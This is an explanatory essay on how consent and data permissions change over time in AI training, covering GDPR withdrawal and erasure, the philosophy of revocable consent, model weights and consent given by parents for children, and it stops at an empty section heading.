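# Consent and permissions that change over time in AI systems

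## What does it mean for a permission to depend on time?

Consent is an act by which one person allows another to do something otherwise off limits, such as operating on a body, publishing a photograph or copying a voice. Its modern rules developed in medicine. Physicians in the Hippocratic tradition kept most things from their patients. The profession came to accept only after the Second World War that a patient must be able to decide, have the relevant information and choose freely. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, trace this history and note that medical consent covers only a specific procedure, carried out by identifiable practitioners within a defined timeframe.

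Data protection law adopted the idea. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of the wishes of the data subject, the person whom the personal data is about. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process that data. In AI, this is often the company that trains the model.

AI systems strain a permission's time limits more than its other limits. A developer may collect a photograph, train on it years later and use the result for years after that, while the person in it grows up, changes her name, changes her mind or dies. Pistilli and Trevelin call this the "temporality problem". A person consents at one moment, but the data's influence persists in the model's weights (the numbers that hold what it learned), in later models built from it, and in generated content that may itself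 become training data. They conclude that revocable consent becomes "problematic at best and meaningless at worst". "Meaningless" is too strong in general, since a developer can still delete a file or leave it out of the next training run, but removing its influence from the weights is harder.

### The parts of a permission

A complete permission specifies who may do what, with which data, for what purpose, and from when until when. People rarely specify all of this when they consent, but engineers who write permissions for software have to. W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (2018), a standard from the body that maintains the web's technical rules, has separate fields for the party that grants a permission, the party that receives it, the action, and the item the action applies to. Constraints, such as limits of time or place, narrow the permission further. HL7 Europe, which publishes formats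 for exchanging health records, structures its consent record similarly and adds that the choice holds "for specific purposes and periods of time".

AI training stretches the purpose of a permission more often than its other terms. Pistilli and Trevelin describe a voice actor who allows a company to use recordings for audiobook narration. The same trained model could produce political endorsements or financial advice in that voice, which the actor never agreed to. Laws differ in how strictly they limit data use to the original purpose. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), India's data protection statute requires fresh consent for a new purpose unless one of the Act's listed exceptions applies, and model training counts as a new purpose. The GDPR is more flexible when the new processing does not rest on consent. The controller must then weigh, among other things,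 how closely the new purpose is linked to the old one, how sensitive the data is and how the processing could affect the people concerned.

*Consent as Continuing Governance* (2026), a paper on licensed AI copies of real people, treats consent as a set of limits that stay attached to a likeness, so that software checks every new use against the purpose, channel, duration and form that the person allowed. The paper also separates permission from provenance, the record of where a file came from. Even a perfect record of a recording's origin doesn't show that anyone may still use it.

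The timing of a permission can involve more than one date. HL7 separates the date on which a person agreed to a consent from the period in which the consent is in force. An example in IHE's *Privacy Consent on FHIR (PCF)*, a health-data specification, adds a date range for the data. The patient permits access only to data authored during 2022, whenever the access takes place. A permission can also have a delayed start, as in W3C's example for embargoed news photographs, where nobody can exercise the permission before a set day.

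A permission can end by expiring or by being revoked. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026), a design for medical records, models the end of the validity period and the patient's revocation of consent as separate routes from "active" to "inactive". A computer with a clock can detect an expiry by itself, but somebody has to enter a revocation.

### Ana's timeline

Suppose an AI developer holds a childhood photograph of Ana and a set of recordings of her voice. Where EU law is at issue, assume that she lives in the EU.

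| Date | Ana's age | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2006 | 0 | Ana's birth |
| July 2015 | 9 | A photographer takes her picture with a parent's consent |
| July 2022 | 16 | She records her voice under a licence that her parent signed |
| 1 June 2024 | 18 | She becomes an adult |
| 2025 | 18 or 19 | She changes her name |
| January 2026 | 19 | The developer trains a model |
| 1 March 2026 | 19 | She withdraws consent |
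| 10 March 2026 | 19 | The developer logs the withdrawal |
| April 2026 | 19 | The developer trains the next model |

The photograph is older than the GDPR, which dates from 2016. Under a transitional passage in the GDPR, a controller need not ask for consent again if the person gave it under the previous regime in a way that already meets the new conditions. The parent's 2015 consent therefore has to meet conditions that did not exist when the parent gave it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a different rule in India's statute, under which old consents stay valid provided that the organisation sends a proper notice as soon as reasonably practicable.

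The voice recording takes place a few weeks after Ana's sixteenth birthday. Under the GDPR, children can by default consent on their own to an online service's use of their data from age 16, though member states may lower the age to 13. The article that sets this age does not change national contract law for children, and a voice licence is a contract. Ana could therefore be old enough to accept an app's data processing by herself but still need a parent's signature on the licence.

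Ana withdrew her consent on March 1, but the developer's records still showed it as active until March 10. A permission that a system keeps acting on after it has ended is a stale permission. Any system that relies on someone to enter withdrawals by hand will have some.

### Which moment a rule refers to

A reference moment is the point in time at which a rule tests its condition. For data in AI systems there are five main candidates:

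- depiction, when a camera or microphone captured the person
- collection, when the developer obtained a copy
- consent, when somebody agreed
- training, when the developer fed the data to a model
- use, when the finished system draws on the data to answer or to generate something

Whether a photograph counts as a child's data can depend on which date a rule uses. Ana was nine when her photograph was taken and nineteen when a model was trained on it. A database with a single "minor" field will therefore be wrong for some rule, whichever value the field holds.

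Images in a web-scraped dataset are collected again each time someone downloads them, possibly years after the first collection. According to *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), the curator releases a list of links with captions, and each user then downloads the pictures from the original sites. If Ana's family took the photograph offline in 2020, a laboratory that downloaded the set in 2019 would have it, but one that used the same list in 2021 might find a dead link. Legal duties also depend on timing. Under the GDPR, a controller that gets data directly from a person must explain its purposes at that time. One that gets the data elsewhere generally has at most a month to do so, and a controller that later wants to use the data for a new purpose must inform the person before it starts.

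### Three patterns

Rules about people who change follow three broad patterns. When a system applies a rule of one pattern as if it followed another, the kind of error depends on the rule's actual pattern.

Some statuses are permanently fixed by a past event. An abusive image of a child stays illegal after the child grows up. The US federal criminal code, published by GovInfo, defines an "identifiable minor" as a recognisable person who was under eighteen when someone "created, adapted, or modified" the image. It also includes people whose image as a minor was used to make a later picture. If someone gives an image generator a photograph of a ten-year-old today, the definition still applies even if the person in it is now thirty, because it doesn't refer to their present age. A filter that checked the depicted person's current age would therefore let such material through.

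Other statuses hold only at the time of use. Whether a user is an adult is a clear example, because the answer changes on a birthday without anyone doing anything. A service that stores a date of birth can recalculate the answer each time, but one that stored only "under 18" at sign-up will keep treating the user as a child after she becomes an adult, until somebody corrects the entry. Licences with an end date also change status as time passes, as does the embargoed photograph, which goes from forbidden to permitted.

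Other permissions change only when a person acts, as with a deletion request at 18. Ana gains new standing in several areas of law when she turns 18 on 1 June 2024, but her birthday does not by itself delete the photograph or end her parent's consent. The GDPR's preamble confirms that people who consented as children without full awareness of the risks can still ask for erasure as adults, but they do have to ask. It would be a mistake to infer from Ana's date of birth that she has done so. *Consent as Continuing Governance* lists the opposite mistake among its failure cases, which is to treat a past consent as permanent because it has no end date.

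The patterns describe individual conditions, and one law often contains several. The GDPR gives Ana a right that takes effect only if she exercises it, and it also forbids controllers from keeping data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires, whether or not anyone complains.

### Where the data sits

By the time Ana withdraws, her data may have spread well beyond the folder in which it first arrived:

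- The training dataset holds the photograph and the recordings, with captions or transcripts that may carry her old name.
- The weights of the January model reflect her data without containing a file that anyone could delete. So do the April model's, if the developer left her in the training set. Machine unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model behave as if certain data had never gone in, is aimed at this layer.
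- A search index is a separate structure that lets software find items quickly. W3C's own example of a permission to index an archive names a different database for the output, so deleting the original need not touch the index.
- An assistant's memory consists of notes that a chatbot keeps about people between conversations.
- Logs record what users typed and what the system answered, and Ana may turn up in either.
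- Backups are copies that the developer keeps in case the working system fails.
- Other organisations may have trained models of their own on a copied dataset, or adapted one of the developer's.

The GDPR counts storage as processing, so it still applies to a backup tape that nobody opens. For the *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026) of the EDPB, the board that brings together Europe's data protection authorities, 32 authorities surveyed 764 controllers about how they handle erasure. The survey found seven recurring problems, including difficulty deleting data from backups and some controllers' use of poor anonymisation instead of deletion. The authorities rated overall compliance as "average". Each authority chose its own respondents, so the results do not measure how common these problems are. But they do come from ordinary databases, and if it is hard to remove a customer record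 from every backup, a developer who has to search all seven places for data has even more work.

When other organisations hold copies, the law mostly requires the controller to notify them. After erasing data, the controller must tell each recipient to whom it disclosed the data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If it made the data public, it must take reasonable steps to inform other controllers that the person wants links and copies erased. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* that what is reasonable depends on the available technology and the cost. The curator of a dataset that circulates as a list of links may have no record of who downloaded what, and so may not know whom to notify.

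### Four rights

The GDPR gives Ana four ways to respond to a change:

- Withdrawal (Article 7): she may end a consent at any time, and doing so must be as easy as giving it.
- Objection (Article 21): she may oppose processing that rests on a public task or on someone's legitimate interests, and any direct marketing.
- Rectification (Article 16): she may have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed.
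- Erasure (Article 17): she may have data deleted if one of six grounds applies and none of five exceptions does.

Withdrawing consent affects only later processing, so earlier processing remains lawful. The right a person can use depends on the controller's legal basis, and consent is only one of the six that the regulation allows. If the developer trained on Ana's photograph on the basis of its legitimate interests, she has no consent to withdraw. She has to object instead, on grounds relating to her particular situation, and the developer may refuse if it can show compelling grounds that override hers.

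That distinction may soon matter more. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states' governments had agreed a negotiating position on changes to the GDPR on 21 October 2026. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the text would confirm that developers may build and run AI systems on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. Many already do so, though whether the law allows it is disputed. The changes are not yet law, and the European Parliament does not expect to settle its own position until February 2027. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the Council would keep the present definition of personal data. Ana would therefore remain a data subject, but for AI training her practical remedy would more often be to object than to withdraw consent.

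## What does withdrawing consent undo?

Ana's withdrawal on 1 March 2026 can take away only what a consent gave the developer. Philosophers call consent a normative power, an ability to change what other people owe us simply by deciding to, and perhaps by telling them. Someone who drives off in your car without asking wrongs you, but not if you have lent it to him. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, points out that your consent releases the borrower only from the duty he owed to you. Taking the car may still be wrong if the trip is trivial and your family has to manage without it for days. Here we treat the consent as Ana's own for now, since her parent's signature raises different problems.

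### Why people can take consent back

A promise places a duty on the person who makes it, whereas consent releases someone else from a duty. People can ordinarily withdraw consent just by changing their minds, but they can't cancel a promise that way. In *Fickle consent*, Dougherty (2013) asks why, using the example of Alfred, who arranges for a friend to pierce his ear and loses his nerve on the morning of the piercing. The friend must not go ahead, even knowing that Alfred always gets cold feet and always regrets backing out.

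Dougherty thinks that saying it would violate Alfred's autonomy to go ahead assumes what it needs to explain. Alfred's consent yesterday was as much his own decision as his refusal today, and nobody thinks keeping a promise from last week makes a man less free. Treating today's Alfred as a separate person for whom yesterday's Alfred could not speak would cancel promises as well as consent. It would also forbid a tattooist to give a willing customer a tattoo that she will dislike in ten years.

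Dougherty instead compares two rules that everyone might live by. Either the latest decision counts, or the first consent counts, as with a promise. The rules differ less than they seem to, because people could make an irrevocable consent conditional ("only if I still want it on the day"), and people with a revocable consent can promise not to back out. The main reason to let the latest decision count is that people make mistakes. A man in love who tells his partner to come into his home whenever he likes needs to be able to withdraw that consent if the two become enemies. Letting the latest decision count is also easier to follow, since a person who is present can say what she wants now, while knowing what she said last month depends on memory.

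The point about memory is much weaker for AI. A developer doesn't deal with Ana in person. It has a form she signed years ago and no way of telling what she thinks today, so the form is the better evidence. That changes once she writes to withdraw, because the developer then knows what she wants. The point about mistakes is stronger for AI, because hardly anyone who signs a form can foresee what a company will do with a voice model five years later.

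Consent can be harder to withdraw when it is part of a contract. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2017) describes a US appeals court ruling about a man named Reyes, whose car lease included his consent to phone calls. The court held that he could not revoke this consent because he had given it as part of a bargain. It distinguished earlier cases in which consumers had consented "gratuitously", in loan applications, and could revoke their consent. EU law leaves less room for binding consent. A person can withdraw consent under the GDPR at any time, and the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) rule out obtaining it with the same click that accepts a service's terms. A contract can itself be a legal basis for processing data, but only for the processing that the contract needs.

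### Earlier and later selves

Medical ethicists have debated for decades what to do when a patient's earlier and later decisions conflict. The hardest cases involve advance directives, instructions that patients write for a time when they can no longer decide. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* recounts the case of Margo, who had early-onset Alzheimer's disease and was remarkably cheerful. In her directive, she had refused life-sustaining treatment once she could no longer recognise the people she loved, and she then caught pneumonia. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that Margo's past self had the authority to decide her later treatment. Rebecca Dresser, a scholar of law and medical ethics, objected on behalf of Margo as she had become.

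The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains that, in Dworkin's view, a patient's earlier wishes override her current ones only when she has lost the capacity to act out of conviction or a sense of self. Agnieszka Jaworska, by contrast, holds that a patient who still values something, such as her family, should still have a say even if she is too confused to act on that value.

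Ana is a competent adult, so neither view gives her sixteen-year-old self any authority over her. The dispute would matter for an actor who licensed his voice and later developed dementia. If the synthetic voice distressed him, Dworkin's reasoning would favour honouring the licence, while Jaworska's would favour ending the use of his voice if he still cared how he sounded to others.

The philosopher Derek Parfit raised a related problem that doesn't involve illness. A young nobleman with socialist ideals expects to inherit a fortune and signs a document that will give it to the peasants. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise never to do so, even if he asks her to when he is older and more conservative. Sun (2025) uses the story in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?* to argue that the young man lacked full authority to bind his older self, because the older man's request clearly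 gives her some moral reason to revoke the document.

Some philosophers go further and say that someone who changes enough psychologically literally becomes a different person. Buccafurni (2004), in *Advance Directives and the Problem of Personal Identity*, raises this as an objection to following the directives of people with dementia. Applied to data, the idea implies too much. A person who had changed enough would no longer be bound by anything she had signed before the change, but she would also have no standing to withdraw consent, because someone else gave it.

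A developer might object that someone withdrew consent in a panic after reading a news story, without thinking it through. Opinions differ about temporary changes of mind. In Dougherty's version of the Odysseus story, the Sirens' song leaves Odysseus calm and rational but changes his preferences, so that he now wants to stay and listen. People at a philosophy conference voted 27 to 10, by a show of hands, that the sailors should keep him tied to the mast. Dougherty sides with the minority. Sun argues that fear is a good reason to revoke consent, and that the standard should be high for giving consent and low for revoking it. Acting on someone's body without valid consent wrongs them, while holding back when they did consent usually doesn't. A developer could reasonably follow the same rule and treat a doubtful withdrawal as a real one.

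### A change of mind that nobody hears about

Philosophers disagree about what consent consists of. On the mental-state view, which Hurtig defends, Ana consents when she decides to waive her claim against the developer, and when she tells the developer, she is only reporting a change that has already happened. On the behavioural view, she has not consented until she communicates the decision, or at least tries to. *The Case for Consent Pluralism* questions whether the decision, the attempt to communicate it or the communication itself is uniquely what turns a prohibition into a permission.

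Renzo tests the views with the case of a father who watches on a security camera as his estranged son is about to take money from his car. The father can't reach his son and doesn't want him to become a thief, so he silently decides to let him have the money. Renzo thinks this works as consent, although the son still disrespects his father by not asking.

Suppose Ana decides to withdraw her consent on 20 February 2026, sends a message saying so on 1 March, and nobody at the developer reads it until 10 March. If withdrawal works the way consent does, the date her permission ends depends on which view is right.

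| What consent requires | When Ana's permission ends |
|---|---|
| A state of mind | 20 February |
| An attempt to communicate it | 1 March |
| A message that the other side has understood | 10 March |

The earliest date looks unfair to the developer, which had no way of knowing about the withdrawal. Sun, however, distinguishes wrong conduct from blameworthy conduct. On the mental-state view, a developer that used Ana's recordings on 25 February no longer had permission to do so, but nobody should blame it. The latest date has a worse problem. Renzo rejects the requirement of understanding because a spam filter could then prevent consent from taking effect. For withdrawals, the requirement would also let a company prolong its permissions by not reading its mail.

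Renzo himself holds that full consent requires both the decision to consent and a recipient who is sensitive to that decision. If the recipient is not sensitive to it, the consent is defective, and the recipient may owe an explanation, an apology or compensation even without having committed the central wrong.

The GDPR requires a clear affirmative act for consent, so silence and inactivity do not count. Likewise, people who change their minds without telling anyone have not withdrawn consent. Software could not apply a different rule, because it cannot detect a change of mind that nobody expresses. But the rule gives companies a reason to make withdrawal tedious, because anyone who gives up halfway through the form still legally consents. The GDPR weakens this incentive by requiring that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it.

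### What stays lawful and what never was

Under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, withdrawal "shall not affect the lawfulness of processing based on consent before its withdrawal". Withdrawal ends the permission from then on but leaves earlier acts permitted. If Ana's consent was valid, the January training remains lawful.

There is a moral case for the same rule. Sun imagines a surgeon who repairs a patient's broken nose and adds cosmetic work that the patient had refused. The patient loves the result, but the surgeon still wronged him, because consent depends on what the patient had agreed to when the surgeon operated, not on how he felt later. By the same reasoning, if someone consented to what a developer did, their later regret should not turn it into a violation.

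If consent is found never to have been valid, the permission counts as never having existed. That could happen if the developer used a pre-ticked box, failed to explain what the data was for, or gave Ana no real chance to refuse. It could also happen if the developer kept poor records, because the controller has to be able to prove the consent for as long as the processing lasts. A developer that has lost the form may be unable to rely on consent that Ana really gave.

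The table assumes that consent was the developer's only legal basis.

| Act | Valid consent, withdrawn on 1 March | Consent never valid |
|---|---|---|
| Training the January model | Lawful | Unlawful |
| Running it in February | Lawful | Unlawful if running it processes Ana's data |
| Keeping the recordings after 1 March | Unlawful, with narrow exceptions | Unlawful, with narrow exceptions |
| Running the January model after 1 March | Unlawful if running it processes Ana's data | Unlawful if running it processes Ana's data |
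| Training the April model on the recordings | Unlawful | Unlawful |

A developer cannot avoid what the first column describes by switching to a new legal basis on 2 March. Nicosia notes in *When withdrawal cannot be effectively exercised* that, under the EDPB's guidelines, a controller may not ask for consent while planning to fall back on another legal basis if the person withdraws.

Nicosia, a data protection consultant, argues that consent may be invalid if withdrawing it would achieve too little. In one example, an employee agrees to appear in her company's marketing and later withdraws her consent. The company removes her photograph from its online channels within 24 hours, but thousands of printed brochures have already gone out to several countries, and the company knew when it ordered them that it could never get them back. Nicosia argues that the employee's consent may not have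 been valid because the control it seemed to offer was partly an illusion.

If that is right, a developer that knows it cannot remove anyone from a trained model may never have had valid consent to train it. No regulator has adopted this position, as Nicosia acknowledges, and it fits poorly with Article 7(3), under which processing done before a withdrawal remains lawful. It is easier to accept Nicosia's point that people should learn before they sign what a withdrawal will not undo. Nicosia also suggests that some controllers would be more honest if they relied on legitimate interests, because they would not be promising something they can't deliver. That would leave Ana worse off, because she could only object to the processing.

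### Is it wrong to keep running the model?

The disputed row of the table rests on an argument that many people find persuasive:

1. Consent made the developer's use of Ana's data permissible.
2. Withdrawal ends the permission for later uses.
3. Running a model trained on the data is a later use of it.
4. So running the model after the withdrawal is wrong.

The conclusion follows only if "use" means the same thing throughout. If Ana agreed only to training, her withdrawal ends the permission to train, and running a model isn't training. The argument holds only if her consent also covered what the finished model would do, so the wording of the original form matters a great deal.

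**Did consent make the use permissible?** It did if the use would have wronged Ana without her consent. Cloning someone's voice without consent clearly wrongs them. It is harder to say how Ana is wronged if software calculates the average brightness of her photograph and ten million others. People use information about one another all the time without asking, and Schaefer and Wertheimer (2010) observe in *The Right to Withdraw from Research* that conveying information about a person is quite different from touching her.

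**Does withdrawal end the permission for later uses?** The strongest arguments for keeping consent revocable concern the body. Sun's main example is Jessica, a woman who tells her boyfriend to push her off a cliff on a bungee rope if she loses her nerve. At the edge she begs him not to, but he pushes her. Sun holds that he wronged her, even though she was glad afterwards, because nobody has the authority to take away her future self's means of protecting her own body. But Sun limits this argument to the body and accepts that people can give up property irrevocably, as they do with gifts.

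Data may not belong on the same side of that line as the body. The Irish Council for Bioethics claimed in 2009 that a person's biometric data is part of the person and deserves the same protection. Schaefer and Wertheimer call this implausible, noting that people don't feel that they themselves are scattered on the barber's floor after a haircut. They seem right about stored recordings, since copying an audio file does nothing to Ana comparable to what the push did to Jessica.

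Schaefer and Wertheimer examined the reasons for letting people quit medical research because the right to withdraw was nearly universal and almost nobody had justified it. They reject the idea that participants must consent continuously, as people must in sex. A furniture maker who agrees to deliver 500 beds to a hotel or pay a penalty has made a fair contract, even if by the end only the penalty keeps him working. Research differs from such a contract because researchers know far more than participants do, and participants can't predict how burdensome a trial will feel. Researchers can also protect themselves by recruiting extra people, while a participant has no way to spread the risk. Trials also involve the body and depend on public trust. The philosopher Chwang (2008) still argues that participants may sometimes give up the right to withdraw, or agree to pay a penalty for using it.

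Schaefer and Wertheimer then consider a participant who has finished a trial and wants her data destroyed. They conclude that they cannot extend their reasons to this case "without considerable distortion". Any right to withdraw data would need some other basis, such as privacy, protection from discrimination or a property claim.

Their conclusion fits a blood test result kept on file, which imposes no new burden on the person after the blood is drawn. It fits a voice model less well. The developer knows far more than Ana, she cannot predict what her voice will be used to say, and she has only one voice, so she cannot spread the risk. These problems last as long as the model runs. Withdrawal should therefore end the permission for a voice model, for reasons that have little to do with the body.

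**Is running the model a later use of the data?** On one view, the model is a finished product, like a published study. The journal isn't recalled when a participant withdraws after publication, and someone who reads the study years later is not using the participant's blood sample. Similarly, a developer could delete every recording of Ana and the January model would run as before. On the other view, running the model continues the processing of her data. Pistilli and Trevelin write that a person's "digital trace" stays in the model and keeps influencing what it produces.

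Whether running a model uses Ana's data should depend on whether the model can reproduce something specific to her. A voice clone does so with every sentence, and an image model that has memorised her photograph can reproduce it. If her picture only helped a model learn what faces look like in general, running that model doesn't use her data in any sense she has reason to care about. Similarly, a doctor's early patients influence her judgment for the rest of her career, but she isn't using their records each time she sees someone new. European regulators also decide case by case whether a model contains personal data.

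Stem-cell research is a closer comparison than a published study. *Reconceptualizing the right to withdraw in stem cell research* (2026) describes cell lines that laboratories can multiply indefinitely, send around the world and turn into many derivatives. A line also still carries the donor's genome, much as a voice model still carries a person's voice.

Running the model is wrong only as far as Ana's own claim goes, because other considerations can outweigh a missing consent. Someone running from a violent mob, for example, may cut across a lawn whose owner has forbidden it. The developer would point to the cost of retraining and to the customers who have built products on the model. Reliance sometimes counts. In Schaefer and Wertheimer's example, a man who has offered to help a friend move a bureau shouldn't walk away halfway down the stairs.

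Dougherty suggests that reliance should prevail when the other party depends heavily on the consent and the person who gave it loses little by being held to it, as with a landlord and a tenant. A developer's reliance is weaker than a tenant's because under the GDPR it had notice from the start that the consent might end at any time. It could have planned for that, for instance by keeping Ana's voice in a separate component. Its customers had less warning, so they have a better claim to some time to adjust.

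In the simplest cases, cost and principle favor the same decision. Switching off a product built to imitate Ana means losing only that product, and it gives her nearly everything she asked for. Retraining a huge general model because it was once trained on her photograph is very expensive and gives her almost nothing. The difficult case is a general model that can imitate her among thousands of other people, because it makes real use of her data and retraining it is expensive. An output filter, which blocks certain answers without changing the weights, could stop the model from producing her voice for much less money. What the model learned from her data would remain in the weights, but she would no longer hear her voice saying things she never said.

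A developer with good reason to continue after Ana withdraws consent may still owe her something. Sun describes a family who commit a suicidal relative to hospital while she begs them not to. They do the right thing but feel guilty, and Sun thinks the guilt is appropriate because they overrode a real claim. Similarly, the developer owes Ana at least an explanation, and probably compensation if it still makes money from her voice.

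### Does consent run out if nobody withdraws it?

Even if Ana never wrote to the developer, her consent might not still hold in 2036. Pistilli and Trevelin think it weakens over time, as adapted models and recycled output move further from what she agreed to. They call this "consent decay" and draw on Bart Custers's 2016 paper on giving consent an expiry date, *Click here to consent forever*. They compare it with medicine, where agreeing to a procedure once does not authorise repeating it.

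The medical comparison shows a limit on the scope of consent more than on its duration. A patient who agreed to one operation has not agreed to a second, even if the surgeon proposes it the next morning. Similarly, much of what Pistilli and Trevelin call decay is a change to a new use that the old consent never covered.

Consent also becomes weaker evidence of what a person wants as time passes, even if the developer changes nothing. Sun asks whether you could commit today to wearing a particular dress, unaltered, to a gala in a year. You may know everything about the dress, but you don't know whether you will be pregnant by then or still like the style. The age of a consent is therefore a good reason to ask the person again, but not a good reason to treat their consent as void before they answer.

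The GDPR sets no fixed lifetime for consent. Under the EDPB's guidelines, asking once can be enough, though a controller needs new consent if its purposes change. How long consent lasts depends on the context, what it covered and what the person expected. The EDPB recommends refreshing consent at appropriate intervals as good practice.

Jane Kaye and colleagues proposed "dynamic consent" for medical research that keeps using people's samples and data over many years. Participants use an online interface to follow the research and change their choices. Pistilli and Trevelin call for more dynamic models of consent in AI too. The approach suits projects that stay in touch with their participants. But a developer that trained on scraped photographs has no contact details for the people in them, and a company that adapts someone else's model often cannot see the original data, so it cannot find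 the people in it either. Collecting contact details for millions of people just to renew their consent would mean holding more personal data about them.

Repeated requests also cause what Pistilli and Trevelin call "consent fatigue," in which people who face too many prompts stop caring and agree to anything. The EDPB has the same concern about clicks and swipes, since a warning that appears constantly loses its effect. If Ana renews her consent without reading the message, the developer records a newer date but learns nothing more about what she wants.

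A renewal scheme also needs a rule for people who don't reply. If their permission ends, the developer loses permission from many people who never minded, but if it continues, renewal protects only people who read the requests. For an ordinary photograph in a large dataset, it seems enough to ask again when the use changes. A cloned voice can do its owner more harm, so an end date agreed at the start is better, because it takes effect even if she never opens another message from the company.

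## What changes when a child becomes an adult?

A parent, not Ana, agreed to both permissions that the developer relies on. The parent lost the power to decide for Ana when she turned eighteen, but the parent's earlier decisions did not necessarily all end that day.

Lawmakers and research ethicists have considered three rules. The parent's consent could end on the day the child becomes an adult, it could continue until the new adult objects, or whoever holds the data could be required to ask for her own consent.

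### Should a parent's consent outlive childhood?

Parents consent for children because children can't yet judge for themselves, so there is an obvious case for letting that consent lapse once they can. *A Child's Right to be Forgotten*, an article on the GDPR, describes such a rule, which Canada's Public Interest Advocacy Centre proposed to the government in 2010. Organisations would have had to delete the data they gathered during someone's childhood as soon as she came of age, unless she explicitly agreed that they could keep it. This would protect people who don't know that a company holds data about them, and so can't use a right to object.

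When someone's authority ends, the decisions they made under it normally stand. A company's contracts remain in force after the director who signed them retires. Automatically deleting a child's data when she turns 18 also makes a choice for her that she can't reverse, and *A Child's Right to be Forgotten* points out that some people will want to keep the data from their youth. It suggests that controllers could offer deletion at 18 when they know a person's age. A developer with millions of scraped photographs rarely knows anyone's age, so it would have to find out who the children were before it could delete their data or offer to.

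Letting the consent continue suits organisations best. CIPL, a think tank partly funded by companies, argued for it in *GDPR Implementation in Respect of Children's Data and Consent* (2018), shortly before the GDPR took effect. It is also convenient for young people, whose accounts carry on as before. But their silence means very little if they don't know there is anything to object to.

The case for fresh consent comes mostly from medical research. In *When Children Become Adults*, Giesbertz, Bredenoord and van Delden (2016) call the usual word "re-consent" a misnomer, because the child never consented. They appeal to a child's right to an open future, under which adults must not make unnecessary irrevocable decisions for her. However, contacting people costs money, and someone who had cancer as a child may not welcome a letter about it.

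The argument is more complicated for teenagers, who may already be capable of consenting. McGregor and Ott tested how well people aged 12 to 24 could understand and reason about joining a biobank, a store of human samples for research. After adjusting for health literacy and affluence, they found no significant difference in overall capacity by age, and concluded that researchers needn't ask again at 18. Kasperbauer and Halverson (2021), in *Adolescent Assent and Reconsent for Biobanking*, reply that a teenager can be capable of deciding and still have little influence over the decision. In studies of real consent conversations, parents dominated and the adolescents mostly asked trivial, practical questions. Ana could probably understand the licence for her voice at sixteen, but her parent signed it, so she may have had little influence too. That is a good reason to ask her again.

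An organisation that seeks fresh consent must also decide, as with any renewal scheme, what to do about people who don't reply. Much therefore depends on how hard it has to try to reach them.

### What long-term studies do

Many biobanks hold samples from children who have since grown up. Giesbertz and colleagues compare four policies for them:

- Thin opt-out: the new adult may withdraw her samples, but the biobank doesn't contact her.
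- Thick opt-out: the biobank contacts her and tells her that she may withdraw. If she doesn't, the parent's permission still holds.
- Best-effort opt-in: the biobank asks for her consent, but keeps using the samples if it can't find her or she doesn't reply.
- Strict opt-in: the biobank asks for her consent and destroys the samples if it can't find her or she doesn't reply.

They recommend the thick opt-out as the default. An opt-in is meant to provide evidence that people agreed. The best-effort opt-in looks more respectful than the thick opt-out, but it doesn't provide that evidence, because the biobank also keeps the samples of people who never answered. They would consider strict opt-in for riskier collections, such as those with a lot of identifiable genetic data, and for collections that involve commercial interests. They accept a thin opt-out only if the research is very valuable and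 contact isn't feasible, and an independent body such as an ethics committee should judge whether both conditions are met.

By those standards, a company that sells a model of a child's voice should need strict opt-in consent, since the model identifies one person and the purpose is commercial. A photograph among millions is more like the thin opt-out case, because the developer cannot write to the people in the pictures. But the developer would then need an independent body to decide whether its work is valuable enough to justify using the photograph without opt-in consent, and few companies have one.

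Practice varies. *Paediatric biobanking for health*, a review, describes it as generally accepted that research on a child's samples must stop at majority unless the biobank contacts the person again. US rules are looser. Kasperbauer and Halverson explain that only adults can give legally effective consent, but that an ethics board can waive the need for consent if, among other conditions, the risk is minimal and the research would otherwise be impracticable. A 2015 proposal would have made fresh consent mandatory and forced biobanks to destroy samples without it, but regulators dropped it, largely because of the burden on research. According to *Ethical and deontological aspects of pediatric biobanks*, Italy's data protection authority asks for an attempt to obtain new consent but accepts that contacting the person may be impossible or take disproportionate effort. None of the people in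 stem-cell research interviewed for *From consent to participatory governance* knew of a standard procedure.

Surveys suggest that many young people want researchers to ask for their consent again when they become adults, but fewer want a lack of response to count as a refusal. Kasperbauer and Halverson report that, of 211 adolescents in British Columbia, 55% thought it important to obtain new consent at majority, and 54% would let researchers keep using their medical samples if they tried and failed to get it. Their parents were more cautious, at 67% and 47%. In an older US survey of 1,186 adult patients, a slight majority opposed asking for new consent at all. These answers concern medical samples, which many people are glad to contribute, and people may feel differently about a company keeping a copy of their face.

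The Avon Longitudinal Study of Parents and Children (ALSPAC) has followed nearly 14,000 children from around Bristol, England, since the early 1990s. When they turned 18, the study posted each of them an information booklet and a consent form. *The potential for linking cohort participants to official criminal records* reports that the study wanted to re-enrol them and link their data to official records, including records of their earnings, benefits and criminal convictions. The study treated silence as permission, but *Psychotic experiences and disorders in adolescents and young adults* notes that it did not attempt to link anyone who had objected or had not been sent the material. When participants came in for a visit, a fieldworker asked them for explicit consent.

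*A randomised controlled trial comparing opt-in and opt-out home visits* describes how the study also tried to win back participants it had lost touch with. Some were assigned opt-in home visits and others opt-out visits. Among the young people, 3 of 150 in the opt-in group allowed data linkage, against 22 of 150 in the opt-out group. Everyone the fieldworkers asked about linkage agreed to at least one kind, so the gap came from how many people they reached. Those people had already agreed to stay in the study, and their answers don't show what people who never came to the door would have chosen. Still, treating silence as refusal would have excluded some people who were willing to allow linkage.

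### What European law does

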